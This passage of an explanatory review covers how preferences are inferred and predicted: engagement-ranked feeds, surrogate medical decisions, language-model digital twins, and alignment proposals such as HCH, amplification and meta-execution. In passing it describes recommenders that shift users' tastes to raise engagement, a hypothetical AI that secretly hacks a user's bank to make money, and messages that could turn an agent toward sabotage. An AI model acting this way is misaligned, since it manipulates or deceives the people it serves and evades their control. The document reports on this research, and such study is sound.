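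| Author is angry (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06. Engagement is therefore of some use as a guide to taste, but that gain is tiny for a ranking that keeps people on the site so much longer. For political tweets, the algorithm did worse than showing the latest ones.

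The researchers then built each person a third timeline from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of the twenty or so they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the engagement timeline. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built from what people say they want may therefore be more one-sided.

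When several tweets tied, Milli and colleagues included those least hostile to opponents instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The tie-breaking rule reflects the researchers' values, but it applies only where the user has expressed no preference.

This part of the study was exploratory, and the choice of tweets was limited because engagement had already determined about half the pool. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

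### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusions depend on assuming that the reflective self has the user's real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring preferences from behaviour requires some assumption of this kind.

They describe a person as a combination of two things. A *reward function* R gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. A *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and errors:

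planner(R) = behaviour

Even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation couldn't recover the person's reward function, R. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner could simply ignore the reward function.

A traveller who always books Bali may like Bali best and choose perfectly, may like it least and always pick whatever is worst for them, or may have no preferences and book it mechanically. All three explanations fit every booking the traveller will ever make.

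The second and third explanations sound absurd, and the usual way to dismiss them would be Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. But all three explanations of the Bali bookings need only that program and a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

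A realistic explanation would also have to state where people go wrong and by how much. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the realistic explanation longer than the absurd ones, though they offer this only as a conjecture. They do show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite of everything. Reversing both the preferences and the planner produces the same behaviour, and the program is almost exactly as long. These results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a function are short. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is shortest, but they would need to know the true explanation first.

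A recommender can still predict clicks despite this theorem, because that takes only knowledge of behaviour. The theorem matters to a helper who wants to serve the asker better than the asker's own habits do, for instance by moving the bowl of chips, because that helper has to decide which of the asker's choices were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as choosing well. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that mistakes are random. This rules out the traveller who always picks the worst option, but it also means that someone who falls for the same kind of headline every evening would seem to love such headlines.

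Another approach is to model particular biases. In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman estimated people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This helps if the modeller has picked the right biases, which they can't confirm from the record of behaviour alone. Milli and colleagues instead treated survey answers as what people want. That is a normative assumption too, because answering a survey is also behaviour, and the experiments on preference reversals and choice blindness give reasons to doubt some answers.

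People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A system could try to use those assumptions, but people's judgments also vary between cultures and even with the order in which they hear the questions.

### When a recommender changes the user's tastes

A recommender system can raise its score by changing the user's tastes as well as by learning them. If beach resorts are plentiful and wilderness lodges are scarce, a travel site that maximises bookings over many years would do better with customers who came to prefer beaches. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a system trained by trial and error on long-term engagement will keep doing whatever raised engagement.

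In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how recommenders can shift users' tastes. The simulated users behaved more predictably when they had certain tastes, which made them easier to engage. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step and another maximised it over the long term. The researchers scored the content users chose by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

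| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards one kind of content, which was worth nothing by their original tastes. The recommender that considered only the next step also shifted tastes the same way, but less strongly.

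As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues propose including all three scores in what the recommender maximises (third row). This works in the simulation, though it reduces engagement somewhat. On a real platform, the designers would need a model of how people choose to predict how tastes would develop under a recommender they haven't yet released. The penalty would also discourage changes that users would welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera.

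Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful shifting real recommenders cause. Milli and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment in which changing the Facebook and Instagram algorithms had no significant effect on political polarisation for up to three months. This is somewhat reassuring about politics, but it provides little evidence about whether years of use change what people like to watch.

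Another remedy is to have the system consider only the near future. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why this sometimes works, using an imaginary user called Bob. Bob would rate a first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but that dose would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further dose at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total becomes positive at the third dose, so limiting the system to two steps removes its incentive to show him the content. A short limit does harm with clickbait, which gets a high score at once but reduces the user's trust in the platform later. A system that counts only the next step will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

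Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and afterwards he would want it always to show them. The question is which of these preferences the system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for the system and find a flaw in each.

| What the system maximises | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The user's ratings at each moment | It pays to make tastes easier to satisfy |
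| The user's final verdict on everything | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Ratings by the user's original tastes | Old tastes get locked in |
| Ratings by the tastes the user would have had without the system | The system can't help the user develop better tastes |
| Ratings at each moment, without altering how tastes would have developed | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
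| The rating of the next step only | Clickbait pays, and the system is less capable |
| Ratings by one set of tastes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| An outcome that every possible version of the user prefers to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Keeping to the user's original tastes can also fail in a stranger way. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the problem has a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

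### Letting users say what they want

Since late 2025, platforms have begun to let users correct their inferred tastes in ordinary language. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a feature that lists the topics the system has inferred a user likes and lets them type in what they want more or less of. The feature launched for short videos in December 2025 and reached the Explore page in April 2026. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that Threads users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and states a request, and that other people can repost it to try the same preferences. A request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. This limit suits a passing interest, such as a live basketball game, better than a lasting one.

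*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best measurements, from an experiment with 400 people. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The rest wrote a second description using written advice on what to consider. A language model ranked real posts from the social network Bluesky to fit each description, and participants compared their own two feeds.

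Among people who were interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed the interview produced, 29 per cent preferred the feed from their first description, and 23 per cent had no preference. They liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent in the other feed. Written advice made no significant difference. The interview helped most when people had left something important out of their first description. One person asked for sports news and got mostly soccer, until the interviewer asked which leagues they followed.

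The interview could also make a request too narrow. Some participants found the resulting feed repetitive. One who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them, because so many other requirements affected the ranking. A helper who can't see which posts are available may invite people to ask for ones that aren't.

People who had been interviewed also rated the posts from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made them think harder about what they wanted. The questions may equally have created some of the preferences people then used to judge the feeds. Participants rated the posts in the same session, so the results don't show whether they would have liked the feed a month later.

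Writing a good request also takes effort. El Malki and colleagues had 15 Bluesky users build feeds from plain-language instructions over several weeks. The users found new content and filtered out posts they didn't want, but some struggled with the effort, and their comments favoured combining stated intentions with engagement. *PILOT* (2025) reports two studies of another Bluesky tool, in which several kinds of control were useful. Quick reactions helped people steer while browsing, and written rules suited deliberate choices. People also needed to see what the system had recorded about them so they could correct it. A traveller can read the instruction "avoid humid places" and delete it if it is wrong, but could hardly do the same with the vector (1.6, −0.8).

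## How well other people and AI models predict someone's tastes

When the traveller is busy and past bookings don't show whether they would like Bali, a helper can ask the traveller's spouse, a friend or an AI model that has read the traveller's messages. Researchers test how accurate such answers are by asking the person and the predictor the same question separately and comparing their replies. Much of the evidence on how well people predict comes from medicine, where someone else often has to answer because the patient can't.

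### Relatives of patients

Doctors who can't ask a patient about a treatment usually turn to a *surrogate*, who is either a close relative or someone the patient chose beforehand. In the United States, the surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. To test surrogates, researchers describe a hypothetical illness, such as a coma after a stroke, to patients who can still answer. The patients say which treatments they would want, and the surrogates predict their replies.

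Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies in a systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 68 per cent of the 19,526 predictions were right. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that accuracy was 79 per cent for questions about the patient's current health but only 58 per cent for those about dementia.

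The review found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve surrogates' accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies with contrary evidence. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs found that it helped surrogates to hear the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

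Talking may increase surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, an article on older couples, discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. That could leave a doctor worse off, with a confident guess instead of an admission that the surrogate doesn't know. Talking may help so little because people speak in general terms, such as "I wouldn't want to be a burden", which is as vague as "warmth matters a lot to me".

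### Agreement that comes from everyone wanting the same thing

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that a surrogate knows the patient. Another study called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for an imaginary stroke. The first scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the patients' answers. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

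*Cohen's kappa* is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the answers would match if surrogates were paired with patients at random. Both groups said "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance. In a scenario about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. Across all four scenarios, the rate of agreement was 76.5 per cent before correcting for chance.

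If surrogates mostly succeed by knowing what people in general want, a simple rule should do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested one based on surveys of the US public in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if and only if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It uses no information about the individual. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time.

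These scenarios were easier than average, and many described the patient's prospects only in words, such as "unlikely" to recover, so the researchers had to decide how to apply the rule to them. Even so, surrogates who had lived with the patient for years were not measurably more accurate than a rule that treats everyone alike.

The two methods may still fail different people. In a survey the researchers cite, 75 per cent of American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about every patient who would want this, but a daughter who knows that her father is one of them could predict his choice correctly, even if she is wrong about other things.

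### Projection

*Projection* is answering a question about someone else's taste with one's own. A hiker married to a sunbather, for example, may sincerely report that their spouse would love Alaska. Angela Fagerlin, Peter Ditto and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions of patients' treatment wishes were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found, through interviews and questionnaires, that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put aside their own.

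Projection is often a sensible way to guess. If spouses agree about holidays 70 per cent of the time, one who always projects will be right 70 per cent of the time, and should answer differently only with more reliable evidence. Stephen Hoch showed in 1987 that people predicting the opinions of their spouses and peers would often have done better by projecting more.

A helper who assumes the asker shares their tastes is wrong exactly when those tastes differ. If the same helper answers ten taste questions, the mistakes will also tend to lean toward the helper's own tastes, so a sunbather helped by a hiker will get a hiker's destination, hotel and list of drawbacks.

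A mismatch between a surrogate's decision and a patient's preference isn't always a failed prediction, because the surrogate may know what the patient would choose and think it a bad choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

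### What a gift is worth to the person who gets it

Someone choosing a $50 present has to predict what the recipient would like at that price. For *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students after Christmas what they thought their presents had cost and what the presents were worth to them, apart from sentimental value. He estimated that recipients valued presents at between a tenth and a third less than their price. In one survey, students valued gifts from friends at about 99 per cent of their price and gifts from partners at about 92 per cent, compared with about 64 per cent for aunts and uncles and 63 per cent for grandparents. Grandparents were also the most likely to give cash, which lets the recipient choose what to buy.

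Other economists disputed the loss. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway repeated the survey with different people in 1996 and found that recipients valued gifts, on average, at far more than their price. In 1998, John List and Jason Shogren used an auction with real money to give recipients a reason to state their true value. They also found that gifts were worth more than they had cost, though their figure included sentimental value. As with the bets in the gambling experiments, the value people report depends on how the researcher asks for it.

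Price is also a flawed standard, because people normally buy something for themselves only if they value it at more than it costs. A gift worth exactly its price to the recipient may therefore still be a poor prediction. To address this, Waldfogel asked people in 2005 to value both gifts and their own purchases. Per dollar spent, they valued their own purchases 10 to 18 per cent more. That loss is modest, given that the giver has to choose from everything in the shops. But givers can use wish lists and hints, so the figure doesn't measure unaided prediction.

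### A stranger who has already been

A helper can sometimes predict how much the asker will enjoy something without knowing the asker. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009), 25 female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who learned only how much another female student had enjoyed meeting the man predicted more accurately than those who saw his photograph and profile. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a classmate's judgment of their personality. Again, students predicted more accurately when they knew how another student had reacted than when they read the judgment itself.

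Participants expected the opposite, and both groups of women said afterwards that they would prefer the profile and photograph for their next date, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009). According to a later National Science Foundation grant summary, people expect a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, but the two were equally useful. Walsh and Ayton's *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (2009) also found that other people's reports improved predictions, but that people gave them too little weight, especially when they had details of the event to imagine.

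Gilbert's explanation is that people are more alike than they believe. How far that goes depends on the question. Suppose a person's enjoyment is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that is personal, and that these vary independently. The correlation between two people's enjoyment is then

r = shared variance / (shared variance + personal variance)

If the shared part accounts for four fifths of the variation, the correlation is 0.8 and a stranger's report is very informative. This might be true of how charming a date is. If the shared part accounts for one fifth, the correlation is 0.2. A returning tourist can tell the traveller a lot about whether a hotel is noisy, but much less about whether the traveller would prefer a week of glaciers to a week on the beach. The students in these experiments also came from the same university, so their tastes may have been unusually similar.

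### Jokes, spouses and an algorithm

*Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019) compared how well people and an algorithm predict someone's taste in jokes. Michael Yeomans, Anuj Shah and colleagues recruited pairs of friends, relatives and spouses at a science museum and had everyone rate 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their companion's ratings and predicted the other eight. The algorithm, a form of collaborative filtering, used the same four ratings and many strangers' ratings of all the jokes. Given two jokes, the algorithm picked the one the person found funnier about 61 per cent of the time, and companions did so about 57 per cent of the time.

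Choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so neither did well. The algorithm also had the advantage of strangers' ratings for every joke in the test. It wouldn't have those ratings for a new joke, but a spouse could still make a guess.

People still preferred to rely on other people. Yeomans and colleagues traced part of this preference to a belief that a person's way of choosing jokes is easier to understand than an algorithm's. When the researchers explained more fully how the algorithm used other people's ratings, participants found it easier to understand and became more willing to use it. But people can't learn from such an explanation how often the algorithm is right, and feeling that they understand how a friend chooses is little evidence of how well the friend predicts.

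### AI models of a particular person

Since 2023, researchers have tried to predict a person's answers by giving a language model information about them and telling it to reply as they would. Such a model is often called a *digital twin*, although it is only an imitation based on records, unlike the exact copies in HCH.

The best-known early example is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and views. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's transcript and had it predict their answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its answers matched the person's 69 per cent of the time.

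People don't always agree with themselves either, so the researchers had participants take the survey again two weeks later. They repeated 81 per cent of their answers. *Normalised accuracy* divides the first figure by the second:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's own consistency

This comes to 0.85, which is why these agents are often said to be 85 per cent accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading the figure as a plain rate of agreement. Normalising makes sense because no helper can be expected to predict answers that change from one fortnight to the next, but it also raises any predictor's score. If patients repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time, the surrogates' 68 per cent would also become 85 per cent, though the questions are too different for a direct comparison.

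A normalised score also has no natural zero. In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the score from giving everyone the most common answer. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency each method closes.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
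|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A model given only demographic facts scored 76 per cent, barely better than always predicting the most common answer. The model with interviews and surveys did much better, covering two thirds of the distance. Its answers also matched the real person's more often (73 per cent) than they matched the answers of the same model without personal information (64 per cent). Most of a long interview was unnecessary, since the accuracy of the interview-only model fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers deleted 80 per cent of the transcript.

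The interviews and surveys didn't improve the model's predictions of how participants played five games in which they divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and by 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act when money is involved.

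### Why a good average can hide a poor twin

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test on digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic choices. These twins had been about 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent after normalising, on earlier questions that the researchers had held back. The harder test consisted of 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a particular job.

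They measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If the twin answers 6 and the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the accuracy is 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins' answers were higher for people who scored higher.

| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
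| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

By the first measure, all those answers added practically nothing to 14 demographic facts. By the second measure they helped, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Peng and colleagues explain the difference using two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

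The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. This resembles projection by a spouse, except that the bias is toward the model's default answers instead of the spouse's own taste. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so an asker with unusual views would get a less accurate twin. Changing the model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't raise the average correlation above 0.232.

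Later studies reached similar conclusions. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) analysed 12 studies with the same set of twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. They note that randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the participants would leave every average unchanged but remove any information about individuals. They then used a study of how supporters of one political party think the other side sees them, where knowing someone's party ought to help. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some measures, but not reliably the ones that depend on individual differences. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of people's personality scores, also found that many models' predictions stayed close to a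 general guess, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

The results from Park and colleagues are better partly because the questions were closer to the information the model already had. Answers to attitude surveys are good predictors of other attitudes, and the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A twin built from long conversations about travel might predict well whether a traveller would prefer Alaska or Bali, but one built from a personality test and a work history would probably recommend whatever people of the traveller's age and income tend to like.

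For that choice, the twin has to put two places in the right order for one traveller. If most travellers prefer the more popular place, the twin can score well just by ranking places by popularity. But it will then get the order wrong for travellers who prefer the less popular place, and they have the most to gain from a helper fitted to their own tastes.

### Remembering what the asker said

When an asker has already stated a preference, an assistant has to find and use it rather than predict it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, built a test called RealPref with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. One user, for example, prefers traditional Japanese inns to modern hotels, and later asks where to stay in Japan without repeating this preference. Some users state their preferences outright, while others only imply them, for instance by describing a good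 or bad experience over several conversations.

The answers followed preferences less well when users had only implied them. They also got worse as the researchers added more unrelated conversation, up to about the length of a long novel, and when that conversation came after the preference instead of being mixed in with it. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which had followed preferences best to begin with.

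The models more often failed to look for the preference or apply it than to understand the hints. When shown only the relevant conversation and a multiple-choice question, both people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, identified the preference at least 96 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence telling the model to recall the user's preferences helped about as much as more elaborate methods, except in the longest conversations, where searching the history and showing the model the most relevant passages worked better.

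The models also had trouble extending a preference to something new. Someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products, but the models were less likely to apply the preference to cleaning products than to cosmetics. A reminder helped here too. For a task split among many helpers, this suggests repeating the relevant preferences in each sub-question instead of relying on every helper to find them in a long history.

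Since the users and conversations are artificial, the results are better evidence about how models handle a long record than about how people express their tastes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 56 per cent on the multiple-choice questions without seeing any conversation, when guessing would have scored 25 per cent, apparently because the right option often stood out. Guo and colleagues therefore relied mainly on open-ended answers, which a language model graded.

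### Accuracy and the right to choose

In the medical case, a *patient preference predictor*, a program that uses the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient would want, might be more accurate than a surrogate. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed three ways to use one. It could inform the surrogate, replace the surrogate, or be an option that people choose in advance, in the document that records their wishes about treatment. They argued that relying on families had seemed easy to justify because every consideration appeared to favour it. If a program predicts better, respecting the patient's preferences may conflict with respecting the family's role, and someone has to decide which matters more.

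Critics object that a decision can match what the patient would have chosen and still fail to respect the patient. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of basis for a judgment about an individual, much as a court shouldn't convict someone only because most people in a group are guilty. A patient who refuses antibiotics might do so for religious reasons, and would never think "most people of my age and education refuse them". Another objection is that predicting a patient's choice isn't the same as the patient making it.

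Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied in 2022 that these objections don't justify rejecting a predictor. They argued that the patient can no longer choose, whoever decides, and that a relative's guess is also a forecast. This seems right when one forecast replaces another, but it has less force when the asker can still answer. For example, even an accurate prediction that the traveller would pick Bali doesn't justify booking the flight without asking them.

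In 2024, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. This would partly meet the objection about evidence, because the prediction would draw on what the patient had said. Peng and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because digital twins given hundreds of a person's answers still responded more like twins given only demographic facts than like the person. A family might think a prediction reflected the patient's own views when it mostly reflected those of similar people.

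In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 surrogates who had been through such decisions supported the predictor as an aid, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made, even ahead of the patient's preferences. Surrogates also worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minorities. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's wishes.

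Letting patients choose in advance whether a relative or a predictor will answer for them comes closest to satisfying both sides. It also fits Howard's rule that only the person at risk, or an agent they have chosen, may supply the preferences. But many people never write down any instructions, so somebody else has to choose the default for them.

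## Delegating to copies of the asker

Unlike a digital twin, an exact copy of the traveller wouldn't have to guess what the traveller would say, because it would have the same tastes and memories. Nobody can copy a person, but several proposals for aligning AI systems begin by imagining such copies, then look for ways to train systems that behave as the copies would.

### Shared values without asking

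A copy also has to be willing to work on a small part of planning someone else's holiday, but copies of a helpful person probably would be. Christiano expects copies of someone like himself to make an honest effort to help the group reach its goal, and to notice and correct mistakes.

A group made only of copies of one AI agent might also solve problems too hard for any single copy while keeping that agent's values. A larger system trained from scratch could turn out to have different values. Christiano hopes to show that the group keeps the agent's values each time it grows, but admits that the argument isn't trivial and that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned."

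*Iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA) is Christiano's plan for turning the idea into a training method. A person called the *overseer* answers questions with the help of AI assistants. Developers train a new system to give the same answers, use it as the assistant in the next round, and repeat. If everything worked, the result would approximate a large group of copies of the overseer, approaching HCH in the limit.

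### Meta-execution

Christiano's most detailed description of how copies could work together is a procedure called *meta-execution*. It starts with an agent A that "competently pursues some values", and the goal is to build a stronger agent, Meta(A), "with the same values".

The basic unit is a *message*, which is a piece of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. Linked messages form a tree, which can be as large as the task requires because no single agent has to read all of it. A copy of A starts at the top of the tree with a message asking what should be done. It can read that message, but it can't see what the pointers lead to until it follows them. At each step, the copy does one of four things:

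- It follows a pointer and looks at another message.
- It creates a new copy of A.
- It sends a message to a copy and reads the reply.
- It stops and sends its own reply to whoever asked.

A budget keeps the tree from growing forever. The first copy might get a billion operations. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation. A copy that asks for help must give the helper part of its own budget, though the helper can return what it doesn't use. A copy that runs out must reply at once, even if only to report that it needs more.

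When a copy answers a question, the system keeps that copy unchanged and adds a second version that remembers the exchange, so the next question can go to either.

### The vacation question in a tree of copies

Suppose the agent is a copy of the traveller, with a budget of 1,000 operations. The top message is "What should an assistant with these *notes* reply to this *question*?" The italicized words are pointers. The copy follows both and finds a choice between Alaska and Bali, with 998 operations left.

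The first copy creates a second copy, gives it 100 operations and asks whether the passport will be valid in February. The second copy looks at the list of documents and then at the passport, replies that it will, and returns the 98 operations it didn't need. The first copy now has 995 left and continues with other questions, some of which depend on the traveller's preferences. The last column of the table shows where the answers would come from if the copies were of somebody else.

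| Question to a copy | Kind | Copies of the traveller rely on | Copies of somebody else rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the passport be valid? | Fact | The passport | The passport |
| How warm is Bali in February? | Fact | Weather records | Weather records |
| Which drawbacks of Bali are worth mentioning? | Mixed | What they mind themselves | A guess about what the traveller minds |
| How much wilderness would make up for cold weather? | Taste | Their own preference | Notes about the traveller, or asking |
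| Are flight prices worth another 200 operations? | Mixed | How much they care about money | A guess about how much the traveller cares |

A traveller who delegates to copies of themselves can hand out questions of taste as easily as factual ones. A copy that hates mosquitoes will mention them, even though they weren't in the table of attributes that the sunbather gave a helper. Every copy that divides its budget must also judge what is worth finding out. That judgement depends on the traveller's preferences, which the copy shares, so it doesn't need to consult anyone.

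The system keeps the original copies, so it can put each taste question to a copy that hasn't heard any of the other questions. The order of the questions therefore can't affect the answers. Armstrong's first questions had the same purpose.

If the traveller doesn't have a preference, the copies won't have one either. A traveller who has never weighed beaches against glaciers will have copies who haven't done so, and their answers may change with the wording of the question.

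### Copies of the wrong person

The overseer and the user may be different people. A company might train its system to imitate a careful expert and then sell it to millions of travellers the expert has never met. The copies would share the expert's values, including a wish to help, but they would still have to find out what each traveller wants.

According to the alignment researcher Wei Dai, someone who tries to be helpful builds a mental model of the user from everything they know about that user and about people in general. They use this model to work out what a request means, then look for an action that fits the request and the user's values and keeps the user in control. Dai gives the example of an AI system that, when asked to make some money, secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would think this wrong.

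Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which a reasonably able system could probably avoid. He wants the system to be *corrigible*, meaning that it keeps the user informed, in control and able to correct it. A corrigible system can misjudge a user's tastes and still be safe, provided it doesn't hide the mistake or resist correction. This is a good answer for a badly chosen hotel, which the traveller can reject, but it helps less with an omission the traveller never notices, such as a drawback missing from the list.

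Meta-execution could store what it learns about a user as messages. Christiano suggests entries such as "In situations with character {x} the user mostly cares about {y}", with a note on what might change this. Each pair of braces stands for a large tree of further detail. There is no established theory of how to update such entries or make decisions with them, so the copies would improvise, as people do. Dai worries that the copies would improvise worse than people, who inherit and learn much about human values that they can't put into words.

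Copies of an overseer also make the same mistakes. If the overseer is a hiker who tends to assume others share their tastes, a hundred copies may all guess that a sunbather would enjoy Alaska, and their agreement is hardly better evidence than one guess. Christiano makes a similar point about manipulation. A group can outvote one copy that goes wrong by chance, but a clever argument that would mislead one copy would mislead all of them.

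### What gets lost in small pieces

Copies of the asker may be unable to use what they know if they see too little of the task. But Christiano wants the pieces to be small for security. An *attack* is a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a persuasive argument for sabotaging the group. Christiano hopes that any attack on a person has to be fairly complex, so a copy that sees only simple questions will never come across one.

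Christiano offered a rough way to measure the complexity of a question Q:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

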